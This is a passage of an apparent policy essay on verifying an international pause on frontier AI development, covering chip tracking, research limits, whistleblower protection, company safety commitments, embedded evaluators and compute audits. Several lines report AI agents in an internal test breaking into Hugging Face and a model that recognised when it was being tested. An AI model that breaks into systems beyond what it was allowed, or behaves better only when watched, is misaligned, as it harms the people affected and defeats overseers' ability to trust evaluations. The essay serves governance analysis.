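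The proposal still faces the problem of existing chips. The professors acknowledge that a pause might fail without a thorough census, and roughly a million chips may be hard to trace. They also accept that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide. If the trend MIRI cites continued, a project that needed 300,000 chips at the start would need about 1,200 after five years, well below the size that satellites can reliably find. Companies whose models were built into the chips might also become monopolies unless governments regulated them.

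Any rule that limits training but not inference faces a broader objection. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more computing time for each answer, so its abilities can grow without further training. Ansari warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that the effects of extra inference depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of a more complex internal training programme.

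Supporters of a hardwired pause can reply that inference alone would not produce a new advanced model, because someone would still need chips that can train it. But researchers could use an approved model running on millions of permitted chips to help discover methods that need far fewer training chips, and an inspector who checked every permitted chip would find nothing wrong.

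## Verifying research and the conduct of people

Checks on chips can show how much computing a party has done, but not what its officials knew or intended. This matters under a duty-based justification, because a state has to keep its promise in good faith. Suppose one company exceeds a training cap through a counting error and reports it the same day, while another hides a run of the same size. Only the second company acted in bad faith, and its hidden run is a breach even if the model turns out to be useless. To judge such cases, monitors need to learn what people knew, decided and told others. This is an inference, as is the link between consequences and chip counts, and neither appears in proposals for verifying AI agreements.

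One older proposal for nuclear disarmament does connect duty with a method of verification. In *Societal Verification* (1993), Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should give every citizen the legal right and duty to report violations. He thought people should report mainly out of moral obligation. But this duty falls on the person who sees a violation, and it does not explain why the state must comply.

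### Why research is harder to check than chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would restrict research as well as training. The research limits would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered sites, and advances in designing or making AI chips. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. A single discovery can undo much of the effect of limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

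Such discoveries may need very little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. MIRI's draft would leave 16 unsupervised. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight.

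Later stages of research are easier to detect because they need more chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the most capable models eventually have to run large experiments. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips would slow them down.

There are also relatively few people to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Those who continued would probably be the people most willing and able to hide their work.

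This advantage will shrink as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project could then need fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone in the project could undo that training, but that person would be another potential witness.

### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher asks how governments could verify restrictions on AI research, especially inside countries that have signed an agreement, and leaves open which research to ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known AI company, and an academic or small group acting alone. He sorts 28 verification mechanisms by what they target. He discusses privacy and security mostly in general terms, so parts of the table's last column are inferences from how the methods work.

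| Target | Mechanisms | Rated most useful | Cost in privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8, including whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants and sting operations | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering | Whistleblowing intrudes little, but spying and searches can expose private lives and state secrets |
| Known high-risk organisations | 12, including AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of employees' computers and signed declarations | Automated code review | Inspectors may learn company secrets, and employees lose privacy at work |
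| Declared chips | 5, including checks on training methods and on what users ask models to do | Review of training runs for new methods, and monitoring of inference | Customers' questions and companies' training data may leak |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3, including tighter security for algorithms and for models that can do AI research | None | Scientists can share less of their work |

A secret project might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips and then need a large declared data centre to use it. If inspectors there found an unfamiliar method in a training run, they would have evidence of forbidden research. The check fails if the project also has enough hidden chips for the training, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

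Automated review could limit what inspectors learn. Software might report that a company's code contains a new training algorithm without showing anyone the code. But both sides would have to trust the software, and developers might find ways to deceive it. Scher warns that without good safeguards, governments could use some of the 28 mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

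### Interviews with researchers

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff at the sites they visit. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement could ask researchers what they had worked on since a ban took effect, then compare the answers with one another and with the employer's declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest letting researchers see the declarations that concern their own work. A researcher who knows of no violation may still notice that the declared project is not the one she worked on. The two sides would agree on the range of questions beforehand, so inspectors could not use the interview to collect trade secrets.

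Scher and colleagues would allow the researcher's home state to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects her from foreign interrogators, but she may not dare to accuse her government while its officials are listening. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* instead proposes neutral locations and guarantees of safety. Even then, a small, loyal group could agree on a false story.

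Innocent people also give inconsistent answers, because they are nervous or have forgotten. Lie detectors could put more innocent people under suspicion. Scher includes lie detectors because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but he notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 researchers are doing forbidden work, and a test flags 80% of them but also 10% of the innocent. It would flag eight violators and 999 innocent people. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detection, because it could be abused.

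### Protected whistleblowing

Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. If automation reduced the group to 20, the chance would fall to about 18%. The 1% figure is invented, and a government could lower the actual chance of each person reporting by choosing loyal staff and watching them.

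*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of well-known ones. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats.

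The sample cannot show how often whistleblowing works or how many people kept quiet, because the lists contain only people whose reports succeeded. Most of the cases were American, and someone who exposed a secret military project in an authoritarian state would probably face worse consequences.

Reports can also come late. Among 19 cases of continuing misconduct with a known end date, the median duration was three years. A report after three years would come long after the twelve-month response window in Gan's main example closed, though it could still prove that a state had broken its promise. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the misconduct, but half of them went to someone inside their own organisation first. A trusted outside channel might reduce the delay.

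People under surveillance cannot safely report through a website. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer cannot tell who reported something.

Whistleblowers also need legal protection. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty US federal statutes that protect them. Such laws can help an employee who reports her company to her own government. If she reported her government to an international body, she might be charged with treason, so Rotblat wanted the treaty to require every party to legalise such reports. Scher and colleagues would also ban retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancel any secrecy agreements that prevented reporting, and offer them asylum. A state that is hiding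 a violation may ignore the first two protections, so asylum matters most, provided that the whistleblower can leave the country. As a precedent, a 1949 US law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families.

Rewards might persuade more people to take the risk. The American financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* reports that three people received $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. A state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine that could fund a reward. In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed a reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and could recover if the information proved false.

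False reports can ruin innocent people and cause international crises. Rotblat feared that rewarding whistleblowers would encourage false reports, while Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only after independent confirmation. Rotblat would also disregard anonymous reports, but Beri and Baker recommend allowing them because fear of retaliation discouraged whistleblowers in more than 40% of the cases they studied. As a compromise, inspectors could check a site because of an anonymous report, but never accuse a person on that report alone.

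Scientists may be more willing than other people to report violations. Rotblat cites a 1958 poll in six democracies in which 84% of scientists and engineers said they would report secret work on nuclear weapons, compared with 69% of other people. But the poll included few scientists, and answering a poll question carries none of the danger of actually reporting to an inspector.

### Personal declarations and records of experiments

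Scher suggests that high-risk organisations regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, declaring that no forbidden research is active or planned. This is easy to carry out but would not work against a highly competent violator, who could find five people willing to lie. On a duty-based view, declarations are also useful because someone who signs a false one has personally deceived the other parties and cannot plead ignorance of the rule. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. However, an innocent junior researcher could sign for work she cannot see and take the blame for research that her superior hid, so employees should have to vouch only for what they know.

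Records of experiments are stronger evidence, because researchers need to write down their ideas and results. Organisations could keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing work, and give inspectors whatever they request. As with data-centre records, the main gap is unrecorded work.

Researchers could also submit their plans for review in advance. If inspectors later found forbidden research, either the reviewers had approved it by mistake or somebody had bypassed them. Of all the mechanisms on Scher's list, this may come closest to a test of good faith, because it distinguishes an honest mistake from evasion.

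Records can still mislead. A researcher's note about an idea she rejected may look like a plan, and a gap in her log may mean only that she was ill. Searching her computer for missing records would also expose her private messages. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches. States that have strong powers like these may hesitate to use them. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none ever has.

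### Tracking where experts work

Rotblat proposed that scientists' organisations keep a register of experts and note when they changed jobs or stopped publishing. He believed the organisations could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues. If a dozen specialists in the same technique left for an obscure institute, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the institute was doing.

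A single person's movements are much weaker evidence, because a researcher who stops publishing may have had a child or joined a company with strict secrecy rules. Scher and colleagues propose tracking the employment of people who used to work on banned subjects and people in neighbouring fields, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. Employers might avoid anyone being tracked, and a repressive government could use the records to stop scientists from emigrating.

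Governments could also make violations less tempting. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to states seeking nuclear weapons. Many researchers would lose their jobs under an AI ban. Paying them to do permitted work might prevent violations, while a register could at best reveal them.

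### May a state watch its scientists?

A government that has promised to prevent forbidden research has a duty to the other parties to look for such research. But its scientists did not make that promise, and the promise does not by itself give the government a right to intrude on their privacy.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers. They reply that continuing the race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because control of a superintelligence might rest with one to ten people. This may be true, but it compares total dangers and does not address the objection of an innocent researcher who doesn't want officials reading her messages. Scher and colleagues do set one moral limit, saying that monitoring ordinary people's computers would be morally undesirable whether or not it worked.

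Contractualism, the view that a principle is justified only if no one could reasonably reject it, gives a more useful answer. A researcher could hardly object to questions about her work on advanced AI, since a secret breakthrough would endanger everyone, including her. She could reasonably object to surveillance of her home if checks at her workplace would work nearly as well. Close monitoring is therefore easier to defend when it is limited to work and no less intrusive method would be adequate. A researcher should also be able to contest an accusation before she loses her job or her liberty.

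Kant's publicity test permits much of this monitoring. For example, a government can announce that it reviews code at AI companies, and the review will still work. Officials can also announce that they use sting operations, but these are harder to justify because an agent who offers a struggling researcher a fortune may tempt someone to break the law who would otherwise have obeyed it.

A government should settle these limits before it signs. Under the Vienna Convention, it cannot use its own privacy laws to excuse a later breach, so if it has promised inspectors unlimited access, it will have to either break the treaty or violate its scientists' privacy. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. Part of this conflict may therefore disappear as AI systems take over research, but inspectors may also lose many of their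 human witnesses.

### Whether each justification needs its own methods

The table compares what the consequentialist and duty-based justifications require, again as an inference from the arguments. Its last three rows cover methods that serve both.

| | Consequentialist justification | Duty-based justification |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Conduct that raises expected harm, above all a hidden advance that others cannot answer in time | Breaking the agreement or defeating its purpose, even if no harm follows |
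| What evidence monitors seek | How large and how fast an advance is | What people did, knew and intended |
| Whether small breaches matter | Only if they add up, speed a breakout or encourage others to cheat | Yes, though a minor one may deserve only a mild response |
| Why count chips | Hidden chips make a breakout possible | A cap on compute is a promise about how parties use chips |
| Why protect whistleblowers | They may expose a secret project before it succeeds | They can show who knew and whether the breach was deliberate |
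| Why keep records of experiments | They can reveal progress towards a dangerous method | They can show whether the work matched what the party declared |

MIRI's draft is a counterexample to this division. Scher and colleagues argue for restraint mainly because of the risk of extinction, yet they include extensive protection for whistleblowers. The two positions are consistent because someone who works in a laboratory with eight chips can report it, even though satellites cannot find it.

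A duty theorist, too, may want verifiers to count chips. If states have promised to stay below a compute cap, a researcher's honest testimony cannot establish that they kept that promise, because she may not know about a second site. Counting chips is also less intrusive than questioning people, which matters to anyone who thinks verifiers have duties too.

The terms of the agreement therefore determine most of what monitors have to check, whichever argument persuaded the parties to sign. But the justifications sometimes lead to different priorities. Suppose a whistleblower reports that a state laboratory ran a small forbidden experiment five years ago, learned nothing and stopped. A consequentialist with a limited budget might leave the matter alone, while a duty theorist would want the state at least to admit it. Or suppose a company greatly improves its model with a method that the negotiators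 did not foresee and the treaty does not ban. Nobody has broken a promise, but a consequentialist would still want to know. Scher lists a suitable tool, in which outsiders test models for unexplained gains in ability. Such a test can reveal that a model has improved, but not whether anyone broke a rule to improve it.

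## Binding AI companies

A treaty between the United States and China would by itself bind only the two states, not companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each state would have to pass a law that binds its companies and give a regulator or auditor the power to check them. A company might still train a forbidden model even if its government meant to keep the agreement.

### From the treaty to the company

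The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to criminalise the activities it prohibits, both for anyone on the party's territory and for its citizens abroad. An AI treaty would need a similar rule covering what a party's companies do abroad. Otherwise an American firm could move a forbidden training run to a data centre in a country that never joined.

Ratifying an AI treaty may not be enough to bind companies in the United States. The Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas (2008) that American courts cannot enforce a treaty as domestic law unless the treaty provides for this or Congress passes a statute implementing it. Otherwise, a company could put the United States in breach of an AI treaty without breaking any American law.

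International law does not usually treat a private company's conduct as an act of the state unless the state directed or controlled it. But the state must itself take reasonable care, a duty known as due diligence, and is responsible if it fails to do so. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. In 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill, the court added that a state must both pass suitable rules and be vigilant in enforcing them on private operators.

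Due diligence requires a state to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. If a company hides a training run that exceeds a legal cap from a well-funded regulator that inspects often and prosecutes offenders, the state has probably still done its duty. A state that passed the same cap but gave its regulator three employees probably has not. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2011 that riskier activities demand more care, so a state would have to watch its largest AI developers especially closely.

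This standard gives a dishonest government an excuse when verification is only partial. The government can let a company cheat and then claim that the company deceived it, which the other parties would struggle to disprove. The parties could agree on a stricter rule in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space and requires them to supervise those companies continuously. Under a similar clause for AI, a state would be responsible for a hidden training run whether or not it knew about it. That would be harsh on a government that really was deceived, but states can agree to be responsible for outcomes as well as for their efforts.

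### What binds companies in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
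2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time.

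CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists deadlines that the White House and the companies set on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

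The federal government had already softened its June executive order on early access to models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a draft set a period of 90 days, about three times the period in the final version.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. A company writes its own framework and may change it, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law therefore makes a company's voluntary policy enforceable until the company changes it.

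The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

| Instrument | Does an outsider have to check the company? | Penalty for failing to comply |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, an auditor that the company hires | None |
| EU AI Act | Not routinely, but the Commission can examine a model or appoint experts to do it | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
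| California's SB 53 | No, the company only has to describe how it uses outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation |
| A company's own safety policy | Only if the company decides so | None, unless a law such as California's applies |

The larger the fine, the lower the chance of detection needed to deter a violation. Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion could gain $500 million (*G*) by skipping a required safeguard. The largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion (*L*), so by the formula *G*/(*G* + *L*) a 25% chance of detection would deter the company. With a single California fine of $1 million, the chance would have to be 99.8%. That figure is too high for a real company, which might face several fines at once and would also lose customers.

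States can also take companies to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law professor Ellen Goodman names New York, California, Illinois, Colorado and Utah as the states behind most American action on AI. Their rules cover subjects such as model safety, discrimination and incident reporting. A draft bill by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress would displace state law on the safety of the most capable models. If it passed without equally strong federal duties, American companies would face weaker legal requirements than they do now.

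### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first AI company safety policy, which promised stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Other companies followed with similar policies. These promises have proved easy to revise. Anthropic had said it would define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under third-level protections without fully keeping that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

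In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research on the most capable models.

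OpenAI had added its own condition in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment. It also said it would make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

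Both companies were responding to commercial pressure. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that when a company holds back, its rivals gain time to win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first.

A consequentialist can accept this kind of reasoning, since the effect of one company's restraint depends on what the others do. But the conditions work badly when many companies adopt them, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all its competitors. In a close race none does, so a pledge like Anthropic's would restrain no company when the race was most intense.

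OpenAI's condition has a different weakness, which is that each company judges only its own effect on risk. Suppose a careless release has raised the risk of catastrophe to 5%, and four other companies then relax their safeguards, adding half a percentage point each. Each might honestly call its own half point too small to matter, but together they raise the risk to 7%. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also weak if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

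On the duty-based view, it matters what a company promised and to whom. OpenAI announced its condition in advance, so invoking that condition would not break its word. Anthropic withdrew a promise that employees, customers or legislators may already have relied on, and usually only the people who received a promise can release the company from it. Anthropic could reply that it had always presented the policy as open to revision, but that would make the original pledge closer to a statement of intent than to a promise.

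Neither condition overcomes the argument from consent, under which a rival's recklessness is no excuse. Scott Alexander's rule about defeat is slightly more lenient, allowing an exception when those who hold back would be defeated by those who don't. But that exception seems not to cover a company that would only lose customers for a few months, which is more like a blogger losing subscribers to a dishonest rival than a country losing a war.

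Companies may also lose less to Chinese competitors than they fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* accepts that American companies would lose revenue in a slowdown but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. It also points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A company that gives up a large share of its compute therefore falls behind by less than one might expect.

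A company could instead tie its promise to the danger of its own systems. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this conditional pacing, as opposed to a limit that always applies. IFP proposed a version in which experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as new applications. A rival's cheating does not weaken this condition. However, someone has to measure the danger, and a company under pressure will want a low result.

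### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Dario Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. AI companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei said that evaluators would make any promise about pacing verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank does not choose its supervisor.

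Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan, which is to give evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman said this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Until recently, outside experts mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough:

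- A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an internal test.
- The risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model.
- A model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers could not say whether it was safe.

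Apollo sells evaluations and has since started work at OpenAI, so it has a stake in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in supports Apollo's first point.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, comes fairly close to the proposal. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before publishing anything.

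OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower and gives four organisations separate tasks. METR will examine alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI has agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

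Critics say this falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or trade secrets, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would cover less than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other observers raise similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read staff's internal messages about their work.

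OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations credible. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord but does not meet the promise of employee-like access.

An evaluator who can speak only to approved employees is unlikely to meet the one who knows about an undeclared project, and a whistleblower would have to find another channel. Time also limits what evaluators can check. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

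Amodei (2026) went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law requiring embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, audits, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. A law could also settle who chooses the evaluators and what a company may hide from them, terms that each company now negotiates for itself.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow AI development together risk breaking American competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a limit on output, in which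 case even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal.

A society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, claiming that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, ruling that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to train more slowly because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

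According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a joint promise to slow down very differently under antitrust law from a joint investment in safety research where each company sets its own schedule. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, but only partial protection to a pacing agreement. Amodei's first step avoids the problem because a company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals. For the second step, he suggests that the government mediate or waive antitrust rules.

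Companies could use a waiver to keep out newcomers or to delay products that would lower prices. Congress could avoid much of this risk by setting the limit itself, because the companies would then be obeying a law and would not need to agree with one another. An international norm applied through domestic law would work the same way, and it could also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

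### Accounting for compute

Amodei compares his speed limit on self-improving AI to the American and Soviet limits on missiles. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles but cannot measure a rate of self-improvement. Checking compliance therefore requires evidence from inside the company, whoever sets the limit.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips depends on these audited reports. For example, to enforce a rule that a company must wait three months before using a new model in its own research, an auditor has to confirm that the computers it can see are not running the model and that the company has no computers it cannot see. Lifland says he has medium confidence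 in these arguments.

Compute reports would also make it possible to limit research, not just large training runs. If a rule delays only training runs, researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. Capability could then jump when the next run begins, and rivals could steal the unused methods before that.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the procedure in four steps.

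**Logging.** The company records every job its chips run, including the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours used. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code and the data. For a customer's job, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the result. If an AI agent started the job, the company records which agent.

**Classification.** The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. AI tools and human reviewers then sort jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Work that serves both safety and capability counts as capability work, which makes it harder to relabel ordinary research as safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define.

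**Publication.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and an estimate of the error. In their example, a company that isn't pacing divides its compute like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Other research | 4% |
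| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capabilities therefore take up 66% of the compute, including the customer work that feeds back into training. In a second example, with pacing, that share falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%. The company could keep earning money from its existing models while slowing its research.

The report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects labeled as something other than capability research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If disguised capability work used 10% of all the compute under those labels, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If it used 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognize the disguised work from its description.

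An outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it in documents where lying has consequences, first in the framework that California requires and later in their financial statements. Executives could still lie, and staff could deceive their leaders. But a chief executive who faced a penalty for a false report would have good reason to check it.

Dean and Larsen consider this basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditor. This estimate is for a proposed system and assumes that companies accept the additional measures. No one has measured the error rate at a company.

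How useful such an audit would be depends on the limit. Suppose the 6% refers to a company's total compute. A company that reported using 20% of its compute for capabilities might really be using 26%, which is still far below 66%, so the audit could confirm a large slowdown. Under a cap of 10%, which Lifland gives as an example, the true share could be 16%, which is 60% more than the rule allows.

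For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's draft, those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about six months and 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours. An audit with this error rate could therefore support a rule about how fast companies advance, but not a strict ban on training above a low cap.

A foreign government would also have to believe the result. Beijing has little reason to trust an auditor that OpenAI pays, and Washington would be equally wary of one hired by a Chinese company. The logs could help because they contain much of what inspectors would need to re-run samples of the work at a site both governments trust.

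## What to do about a suspected violation

Better evidence of cheating achieves little if no government is prepared to act on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) quotes his argument that a violator will not be deterred by likely detection "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". The deterrence condition *G*/(*G* + *L*) assumes that a violator loses something if caught. A violator who expects no response expects to keep the gain even if caught, so no detection rate is high enough to deter it.

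Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished four consequences of getting caught. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may respond politically, rearm to where it would have been without the agreement, or rearm beyond that point. Iklé expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He thought merely restoring the old balance would deter few cheats, who could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

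That last argument is weaker for AI if both sides prefer a joint pause to a race, because losing the pause would then be a penalty. It still applies in full to a government that never valued the pause, perhaps because it signed under a trade threat.

### Responses from mild to severe

The proof needed for each response below is a judgement. The more a response would hurt an innocent party, the more evidence it needs.

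| Response | Proof needed | Cost to the party that uses it | Effect on a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | An unexplained sign | It warns the suspect | Clears up mistakes, but a cheat can stall |
| Challenge inspection | Credible information about a particular site | It may have to admit inspectors in return | Works only with the suspect's consent |
| Publicity | Evidence that outsiders can check | It may expose intelligence sources | Slow and uncertain |
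| Sanctions and chip embargoes | Enough to persuade allies and suppliers | Lost trade and retaliation | Painful, but seldom brings a quick reversal |
| Release from one's own limits | Strong evidence of a serious breach | It brings back the danger that the limits reduced | Deters a state that prefers the agreement to a race |
| Sabotage or force | Near certainty, and no time for anything milder | Retaliation, possibly nuclear war | May delay a project, at extreme risk |

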